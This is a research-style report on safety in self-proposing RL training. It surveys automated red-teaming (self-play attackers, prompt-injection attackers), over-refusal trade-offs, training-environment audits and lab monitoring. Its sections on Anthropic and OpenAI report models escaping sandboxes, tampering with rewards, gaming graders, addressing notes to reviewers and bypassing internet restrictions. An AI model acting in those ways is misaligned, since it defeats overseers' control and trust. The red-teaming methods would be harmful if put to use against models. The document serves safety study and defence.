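Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, looked for a way to keep the attacks varied. The first author, Andrew Zhao, went on to lead the work on Absolute Zero. Earlier attackers earned more for a reply with an unsafe score of 0.96 than for one with 0.83, a difference that the researchers considered almost meaningless. In DiveR-CT the scores only have to reach a chosen average, such as 0.7, and the attacker otherwise earns its reward mainly for novelty. In outline, training maximises

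- novelty − λ × (0.7 − average unsafe score),

where the weight λ grows while the average is below 0.7 and shrinks once it is above.

DiveR-CT also changes how novelty is measured. An earlier method compared each new request with the average of all previous ones. Once the history holds 10,000 requests, another copy of an unusual one barely changes that average, so the attacker can repeat it with almost no penalty. DiveR-CT compares a new request only with the 16 most similar earlier requests, so copies lower its novelty score immediately. R-Diverse's penalty for repeated mathematics questions includes a similar term based on the closest earlier question.

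| Attacker's training | Attacks that succeed | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Success plus average novelty | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Most of the increase in variety of wording came from rewarding novelty, and DiveR-CT's changes added the rest. Lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the attacks' success rate by nearly 40 points and increased variety only slightly more. The chatbot attacked in these tests was based on GPT-2, which was already very old, but DiveR-CT also produced more varied attacks against two Llama chat models. The variety was also useful for training, because a chatbot trained to refuse DiveR-CT's attacks resisted other attacks better than one trained on less varied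 sets.

A developer could treat the learnability reward in the same way, by giving the same score to every task within a band of difficulty and using the rest of the reward to spread tasks across the intended subjects. This is an inference, since DiveR-CT's experiments involved only attacks.

### One model on both sides

An attacker can also get stuck because its opponent never changes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 human-readable seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar to harmful ones. The attacker rewrites a seed to make it more deceptive while keeping its intent, and the defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

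A judge model called WildGuard then labels the exchange. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Without the reward for answering harmless requests, it could do well by refusing everything. The attacker's rewards are the opposite of the defender's, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

Compared with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. An earlier abstract by Liu, Jiang and colleagues gives the figure as 21.8%. A count of tactics is easier to interpret. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent used one tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. If *p* is the share of attacks that use a tactic, the effective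 number of tactics is

- 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

This comes to 1.9 with the fixed opponent and 4.6 in self-play. Self-play clearly helped, but 4.6 out of 35 is still a narrow repertoire. *DACE* (2026) divides *H* by its largest possible value and treats a low result as a sign of collapse. By that measure, the attacker trained against the fixed opponent scores about 0.18 and the self-play attacker about 0.43. A developer could calculate the same ratio for the topics of ordinary self-proposed tasks.

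### A guarantee that depends on equilibrium

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one, and the attacker scores the opposite. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which would score at least 0, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

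The theorem does not show that training will reach this state, and the researchers acknowledge that reaching it exactly is hard. *DACE* describes a more typical outcome, in which the attacker settles on a few successful patterns and the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones. Self-RedTeam's own results fall well short of the guarantee. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection worked on Qwen2.5-7B 86% of the time before training and 49% of the time afterwards. A method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation succeeded for 88% of the harmful goals tested before training and 80% afterwards.

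The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt at all. The real attacker rewrites a given seed and has to keep its meaning, so it never searches most of the possible prompts. "Safe" means only that the judge scores the reply as safe. And the proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas a language model usually draws its replies at random. If a defender gave an unsafe reply with probability *q* and otherwise a perfect one worth 1, its average score would be

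- (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*.

This stays at or above 0 until half the replies are unsafe, so the argument no longer rules out an occasional harmful reply.

The theorem's proof also doesn't match the actual training. To account for the extra rules in their reward, Liu, Jiang and colleagues restate the game so that the defender may not refuse harmless requests, and say that the guarantee carries over unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restated game forbids. Using a defender that refuses all harmful requests and safely answers all harmless ones would repair the argument, but it would then assume that the model could learn to tell the two apart perfectly, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

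Sharing weights also causes trouble, because the theory assumes each side can choose its strategy freely. When Llama-3.1-8B played both roles, its attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, consider shared weights reasonable when one role sets mathematics problems for the other, but not when one role attacks the other. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is by definition unsafe as a defender, and they train two separate models.

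### Practising on past failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model for both roles, but they add a memory of its failures. The model trains on 5,000 harmful goals. A judge model scores each reply from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. If the score is *S*, the rewards are

- (*S* − 1)/4 for the attacker;
- (5 − *S*)/4 for the defender.

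A reply that scores 2 therefore earns the defender 0.75 and the attacker 0.25. When the defender's reward is too low, the software stores the attack for later practice. When the attacker's reward is too low, it stores the goal. It then chooses stored items by the priority

- (1 − *r*) + *c*√(ln *N*/(*n* + 1)),

where *r* is the item's latest reward, *n* the number of times it has been replayed, *N* the number of items in the pool, and *c* a constant. With 100 items and *c* = 0.5, an item with a reward of 0.25 that has been replayed nine times gets a priority of about 1.09. An item with a reward of 0.5 that has never been replayed gets about 1.57 and goes first, although the model did better on it. This stops the same few failures from taking up all the practice.

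On Qwen2.5-7B, six kinds of attack succeeded 78% of the time on average before training and 2% afterwards. Training without replay lowered the average to about 5%, so self-play brought most of the improvement, and replay cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half. The benefit of the priority formula is less clear. Replacing it made Qwen's results worse, but on Mistral three of the six attacks succeeded slightly less often without it, which contradicts the paper's claim that the full system was always best.

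The software removes an item from the pool once the defender model handles it well enough. If the model later loses that ability, the items left in the pool won't show it. A developer using this method could keep the removed items to test later checkpoints.

### The judge's errors become lessons

All these systems depend on a judge model, and an attacker can learn the judge's quirks instead of the defender's weaknesses. Zhao, Xu and colleagues checked for this by scoring the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. The attacker trained only for success did much worse on the second classifier. The drop was smaller for attackers with more moderate success targets, and DiveR-CT did better than the other methods at similar success rates.

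The judge also affects which subjects the attacker explores. When the researchers switched to a newer classifier with more categories of harm, DiveR-CT began to find attacks related to cybersecurity, which it had never produced with the old one. A developer who saw only the first run might have concluded that the chatbot was safe in that area. When a red-teaming run finds no attacks on a subject, the cause may therefore be the judge.

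A poorly chosen reward can make the errors worse even if each label is accurate. Paulus and colleagues point out that if the attacker earns the opposite of the defender's reward, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. They also have the judge compare two replies, because it is hard to score single replies consistently. When the gate is weak, a proposer of ordinary tasks can take a similar shortcut, because badly formed tasks easily make a solver fail.

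Liu, Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that their model did more than learn to score well with its judge. It also improved on tests scored by other judges, and when they trained it with a judge from a different family. This is reassuring, but less so because Wong and colleagues found that different judges' mistakes are related.

### The by-products are hazardous too

The replay pool in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* stores attacks that worked. The trained attacker may be more dangerous than the pool because it can write new attacks. Wang and colleagues report that their attacker succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.5% of the time against Claude 3.5, although it had trained only against itself.

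Liu, Jiang and colleagues plan to require people to accept terms of use before downloading the trained models. They also suggest running a safety classifier while the model is in use, and adding standing instructions to refuse requests in the format used for attacks. The last measure is weak once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave the instructions out.

A developer who screens self-proposed tasks creates similar material. A log of the tasks that a hazard filter rejects helps reviewers find the filter's mistakes, but it is also a ready-made set of hazardous exercises, some with working verifiers. The developer should store the log apart from the ordinary task pool, limit access to the people who review it, and prevent any process from drawing examples for the proposer from it.

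### Would safety tasks from an attacker keep a model safe?

These methods could be used to add an attacking role to a self-proposing loop, so that the solver practises refusing harmful requests as well as solving puzzles. The main danger is that the solver would learn to refuse too often or lose some of its other abilities.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured both. In the table, "fixed attacks" means training only as a defender, on requests that don't change. "Ordinary examples" are the original model's answers to harmless prompts, which the defender trains on at the same time. "Harmless lookalikes" are innocent requests worded to seem dangerous.

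| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed (%) | Harmless lookalikes answered (%) | Chat win rate (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 | 80.4 |
| Fixed attacks + ordinary examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 | 74.6 |
| Self-play without written reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 | 79.9 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 | 69.1 |
| Self-play + ordinary examples | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 | 74.3 |
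| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 67.5 | 98.4 | 24.7 | 77.3 |
| Fixed attacks + ordinary examples | 25.9 | 94.1 | 22.6 | 68.1 |
| Self-play without written reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 23.3 | 70.1 |
| Self-play | 14.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 54.7 |
| Self-play + ordinary examples | 21.4 | 93.6 | 21.4 | 69.3 |

Self-play made both models much harder to trick, but on its own it badly damaged their chat quality and their ability to follow instructions. Adding ordinary examples repaired most of the damage but lost some of the safety gain. For Qwen, the required reasoning format seems to have caused most of the damage, because the version without it followed instructions almost as well as the original. *MAGIC* (2026) similarly reports that forcing a reasoning format on the defender reduced its general ability, so the researchers required it only of the attacker. But Llama without written reasoning refused nearly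 half the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so dropping the format isn't a safe default.

That same Llama model answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in another test, XSTest, up from 92.4% before training. A developer who relied on XSTest would have thought that over-refusal had fallen.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* has weaker evidence on both points. Scores fell for all three models on all six ability benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 74.4 to 69.9, although Wang and colleagues describe the models' abilities as largely preserved. In a test of over-refusal, the trained models refused about 25% of safe requests. This was less than with the other defences tested, but the paper gives no figure for the original models. The training goals are all harmful and any refusal earns full marks, so the reward does nothing to discourage over-refusal. *MAGIC* adds a separate reward for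 refusing only when appropriate, much as Self-RedTeam does.

A developer may not need a live attacker. Training Qwen2.5-14B on fixed attacks achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement from self-play with ordinary examples. On disguised requests from HarmBench, fixed attacks did as well as self-play for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly better for Llama. The results in the table may also overstate the benefit of self-play, because WildJailbreak supplied both the training seeds and the requests for this test. Fixed attacks are safer to handle, since no model has to learn to write new ones, and a person can read them beforehand.

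This is only part of the safety-aware training that Zhao, Wu and colleagues called for after the "uh-oh moment". It trains the solver's responses to harmful requests, which is where Absolute Zero's models got worse. But in the "uh-oh" passage, a proposer was reasoning about how to outsmart others, and training a model to attack would reward that kind of reasoning. In a system with shared weights, this could strengthen the behavior that led Zhao, Wu and colleagues to call for safety-aware training. Using a separate attacker, as Paulus and colleagues recommend, or a fixed set of attacks would avoid this.

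Neither Self-RedTeam nor *Be Your Own Red Teamer* combined safety practice with self-proposed puzzles, so it is unclear how many safety tasks would prevent the loss of refusals. A useful experiment would repeat the same Absolute Zero run with different small shares of safety tasks, half harmful and half harmless, and measure refusals on each kind as well as performance in mathematics and programming.

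### Auditing checkpoints with an attacker that adapts

The other use of red-teaming is to test the model at each checkpoint without changing the training data. Fixed tests become less informative once a model has trained on similar material. In Self-RedTeam, a comparison model trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies to them, but many disguised requests from other collections still drew harmful replies. A developer who mixed safety tasks into training would therefore need to test the model on material those tasks hadn't covered.

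*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker mainly looks for prompt injections, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. It can try an attack on the defender, see what happens and revise it. The software rejects attacks that a real attacker could not carry out and gives them no reward.

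The researchers trained GPT-Red against several different defenders at once so that it would learn to look for each model's weaknesses. It found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in scenarios from a 2025 competition it found more than human red-teamers did. OpenAI has used it or its predecessors to train and evaluate each of its main models since GPT-5.2. These are the company's own results, and the paper says the problem is far from solved.

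Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is designed to test a wider range of behaviour. One model plays the users and tools around the model being tested, and another scores the resulting conversations. Petri suits systems that propose their own tasks better in one respect, because an auditor could use it to look for deception as well as compliance with harmful requests. Neither Absolute Zero nor SCOPE reports an audit of this kind.

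Comparisons between checkpoints require some care. Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as a success for the attacker if at least one of its attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

- 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

A checkpoint that fails 2% of attempts would fail 2% of scenarios with one attempt each and about 64% with fifty. An attacker that learns from each attempt does better still. The developer therefore has to use the same version of the attacker, with the same number of attempts, at every checkpoint. Otherwise, extra attempts or a better attacker could be mistaken for a decline in the model's safety. The developer can also run a newer attacker alongside the old one to find weaknesses the old one misses.

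The audit's results should stay out of the reward, for the same reason that a second hazard filter's results should. The audit should also include harmless requests, or a checkpoint that refuses everything will look perfect. It should still include harmful requests that use no clever attack, because Absolute Zero's models became less safe on those.

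## What do large developers check in their training tasks today?

The companies that train the largest models check the material they train on. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of these checks in the second half of 2026, after their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Neither account describes a model that sets its own tasks during training, but they are still relevant because Anthropic found that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them.

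### Who writes the environments?

People still write many training tasks. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how data companies build copies of programs such as PowerPoint and hire consultants or designers to write the grading criteria. For programming tasks, these companies buy other firms' code, including its bugs and the engineers' fixes.

The December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes in detail training environments written by a model. An agent received a category of task, such as planning a trip, and collected data for it in a database. It then wrote tools for searching the database, along with a task, a solution and a program to check solutions. It gradually made the task harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Other agents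 wrote about 50,000 questions for training in web search.

DeepSeek's agent did much the same work as a proposer, but it produced a finished collection of environments. At an hour each, one reviewer could have checked them all in about 1,800 hours, which is roughly a working year, or a month for a team of twelve. Absolute Zero has no such collection until the run is over. Neither DeepSeek's filter nor Absolute Zero's gate checks a task's subject.

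Some coding systems write new tasks during training. *Arctic-SWE*, from the data company Snowflake, mentions one called FrogNano, which scored 61.5% on a benchmark of real software faults. Snowflake reached 62.0% by training a 4-billion-parameter model on an existing set of tasks, with about a sixth as many practice attempts. Snowflake is comparing its own method with someone else's, and the two methods differ in more than their tasks. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that newly written tasks train a model better than a fixed, auditable set.

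Much less is public about the largest American developers. Anthropic says it was making environments at a record pace by spring 2026, but it doesn't say how many of them a model wrote. OpenAI's August account of its safeguards doesn't give a figure for model-written environments either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies let a model propose its own training tasks.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

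The fullest account of environment checks is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The company started building monitoring tools around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had noticed only late in training that this model tended to cheat on its tasks. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run. But a person still had to judge each environment the review flagged, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

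In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward now has to meet. The people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. The problems included broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

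The 10% is a share of environments. The faulty ones could have supplied much more or much less than a tenth of what the models learned from, because one environment may contain many tasks and a run may use some environments far more than others. The figure also doesn't measure hazardous content, since all the faults that Anthropic names concern whether an environment works and rewards the right thing. An environment that taught a model to write exploits, and scored the exploits correctly, would have none of these faults.

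Other audits have found many scoring faults. Snowflake examined three public collections of programming tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments released by Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, leaked information through the code's change history. They are proposing to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. Citing conversations with employees, they also say that Chinese developers usually assign too few people to this work because the work slows down developing new models.

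These rates measure different faults in different collections, so they can't be used to rank the developers. Fixing scoring faults also improves the product, which helps an overseer because developers already have a reason to do it. Snowflake's models became more accurate when the company removed the faulty tasks or strengthened their tests. A developer can't expect the same benefit from removing well-made tasks on a hazardous subject, and may be slower to do it.

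### When people overrule the alarm

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated system's flags as false alarms when the environment was in fact faulty, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the automated system more precise.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flags were false, or how often reviewers were wrong. A developer who screens self-proposed tasks could measure this by sending some dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision.

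In a statement about its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic has also committed to reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses after pretraining. It will look for serious conflicts with the constitution and describe the process in its Risk Reports. This is closer to a check on content than the search for broken tasks is, and sampling would also work in a self-proposing loop. However, the commitment covers only conflicts that Claude can detect, so the review would miss any blind spot that the reviewer shares with the model under review.

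### What faulty environments can teach

To test how much damage faulty environments can do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of them. All were real environments in which a model had cheated during an earlier run or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The researchers then put the model in simulated situations, some based on the summer's incidents. It broke out of its simulated sandbox (a computer environment closed off from other systems) and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

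Neither the model before the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved this badly in the cybersecurity simulations, so the environments are a likely cause. But the extra training used a high concentration of faulty environments, so the result doesn't show what happens when a tenth of a production mix is faulty. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents and that the faults they missed contributed to the ones that occurred. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it.

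A self-proposing loop could produce a similar concentration by accident. If the solver sometimes cheated successfully on one type of task, the learnability reward would encourage the proposer to generate more tasks of that type, even if the proposer didn't understand the loophole. This follows from the reward formula and was not tested in Anthropic's experiment, which did not involve a proposer.

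Anthropic has also reversed training after finding a problem. In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

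After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. A related classifier, used for evaluations, blocks attempts to probe or escape the sandbox before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Wong and colleagues found this problem when a monitor's verdict affected the reward. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

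### Reasoning that graders weren't supposed to see

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, a fault that reading every task would not have revealed. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the fault to several misconfigurations in its training software and added technical measures to make a repeat less likely. OpenAI similarly reported in May 2026 that some of its runs had graded reasoning by accident.

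In Absolute Zero the verifier checks only the answer, so there is little danger of the reasoning affecting the reward. The danger would rise if a developer added a judge that read whole replies and contributed to the reward. A simple precaution is to give the grader the same answer twice with different reasoning, both before the run and at intervals during it. If the two scores differ by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is probably affecting the score.

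### OpenAI's pause and its price

Much of Anthropic's account is about the environments, while OpenAI has written more about monitoring what models do inside them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research computers against escape attempts and to extend its monitoring, which until then had not covered every training run that used tools.

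In the new monitoring system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

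This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (the computation used to run the model), and says the figure varies a lot between workloads. If a training run in which the model proposes its own tasks spent 70% of its compute on writing and attempting them, monitoring at that rate would add about 14% to the run's total compute.

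Despite these measures, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in September after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The company hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which would resemble returning to a checkpoint from before that whole stage of training.

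### A safety case before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

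The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning training datasets with both AI agents and manual review. Under its proposal, graders should penalise attempts to exploit an environment but should not see the model's reasoning. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them later.

The penalties are the most debatable of these measures, given what Wong and colleagues found about imperfect monitors. They would be safer if they were based on evidence the model can't explain away, such as a record that it changed a protected file.

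According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the proposal also calls for several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, though the veto lets any one of them stop a run.

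OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it wrote and any answers it graded. The records of origin that Yu and colleagues suggest would make this possible when a model proposes its own training tasks.

OpenAI has begun to apply some of this. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Thezvi was unsure whether the September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

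### Checking tasks that appear at every step

Anthropic could freeze its environments because they change slowly. A developer can also pause a self-proposing run for a month and read the whole task pool, but the first step after the restart will add new tasks that nobody has reviewed (192 of them in Absolute Zero).

The proposer's instructions, the data gate, the reward formula and the code runner stay fixed during the run, and they can all have a specification and a formal review, as Anthropic's environments now do. A safety case for a self-proposing run would have to rest largely on these components, since most of the tasks don't exist when managers decide whether to allow the run. It could include the content filter's measured error rates, the number of tasks people will read, and the results that will stop the run.

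Sampling can then take the place of a full review. If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen tasks and finds no fault in any of them, the true share of faulty tasks is, with 95% confidence, below about

- 3/*n*.

With 300 tasks, the limit is 1%. Twenty steps of Absolute Zero produce 3,840 proposals. A reviewer who spent a minute on each task could check a sample of 300 from every twenty steps in about five hours. If one proposed task in ten were faulty, as in Anthropic's production mix, a sample of 29 would contain at least one faulty task 95% of the time. Sampling would therefore soon detect faults that common, but rare hazards still call for a filter that checks every task.

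Stops have to be quick, because the loop keeps training while people deliberate. Under OpenAI's limits, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of a problem and the pause. At about 15 minutes per step, as in Shi and colleagues' Coder-7B run, that is four steps, or 768 proposals. A developer could avoid most of this delay by having the software pause the run as soon as a serious alert appears and letting people decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would then waste some computing time, a small amount in a small run but a considerable amount in one that occupies a data centre.

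Going back to a checkpoint would also be less effective in a self-proposing loop than it was for Anthropic, which could identify the environments that had caused Mythos Preview's bad habits and change them. The restored model would have the same instructions and rewards, and might well write similar tasks again. The developer would first have to change the instructions, the gate or the reward, and would need a log of the tasks from the discarded steps to work out which. OpenAI's unalterable records could serve as this log if they included rejected proposals and each task's scoring rule.

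### What the rules require

In the United States, federal guidance on training incidents is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The country's standards institute and two security agencies issued them in 2026. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. They would apply to a solver that escaped its sandbox, but hardly to a proposer that gradually drifted towards hazardous subjects.

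The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training and has a section on synthetic data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

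The template would reveal very little about self-proposed tasks.

| Subject | What the provider must state | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider created any, whether it is text, images or something else, and which models produced it | The number, subjects and wording of the tasks |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | How much of it is synthetic |
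| Illegal content | A general description of measures to avoid or remove it | Details of the filters |

The European Commission says providers need not give details of specific data or the exact mix of sources. The ranges are also far too wide to show a self-proposing run. If each of 38,400 tasks were 300 tokens long, they would total about 11.5 million tokens, a negligible share of several trillion. Providers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and a task pool that grows during training could well count as one.

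It is also unclear which section covers self-proposed tasks. The introduction to the section on synthetic data refers to training on the outputs of "another AI model", whereas in Absolute Zero the same model proposes and solves the tasks. But the question that follows is only whether the provider created AI-generated data to train the model, and a provider using self-proposed tasks would have to answer yes. If the introduction's narrower wording did exclude these tasks, the provider would have to describe them under "other sources of data", which covers whatever the earlier sections leave out. Either way, readers should be able to learn that such tasks exist, but not what they contain.

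The entry on illegal content concerns material that is unlawful in the EU, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. It can't replace a report on hazards, because a lawful exercise in finding software flaws would fall outside it, even if the skill were dangerous. The AI Office also doesn't check individual works when it supervises the summaries.

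These gaps reflect the summary's purpose, which is mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The provider must publish it by the time the model goes on the market, when training is largely over, and update it every six months if further training requires it. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that duty is a more natural basis for questions about a training loop. A developer could still use the optional comment box at the end of the summary's synthetic-data section to publish the topics of the proposed tasks, the share that a filter rejected and the number that people read.
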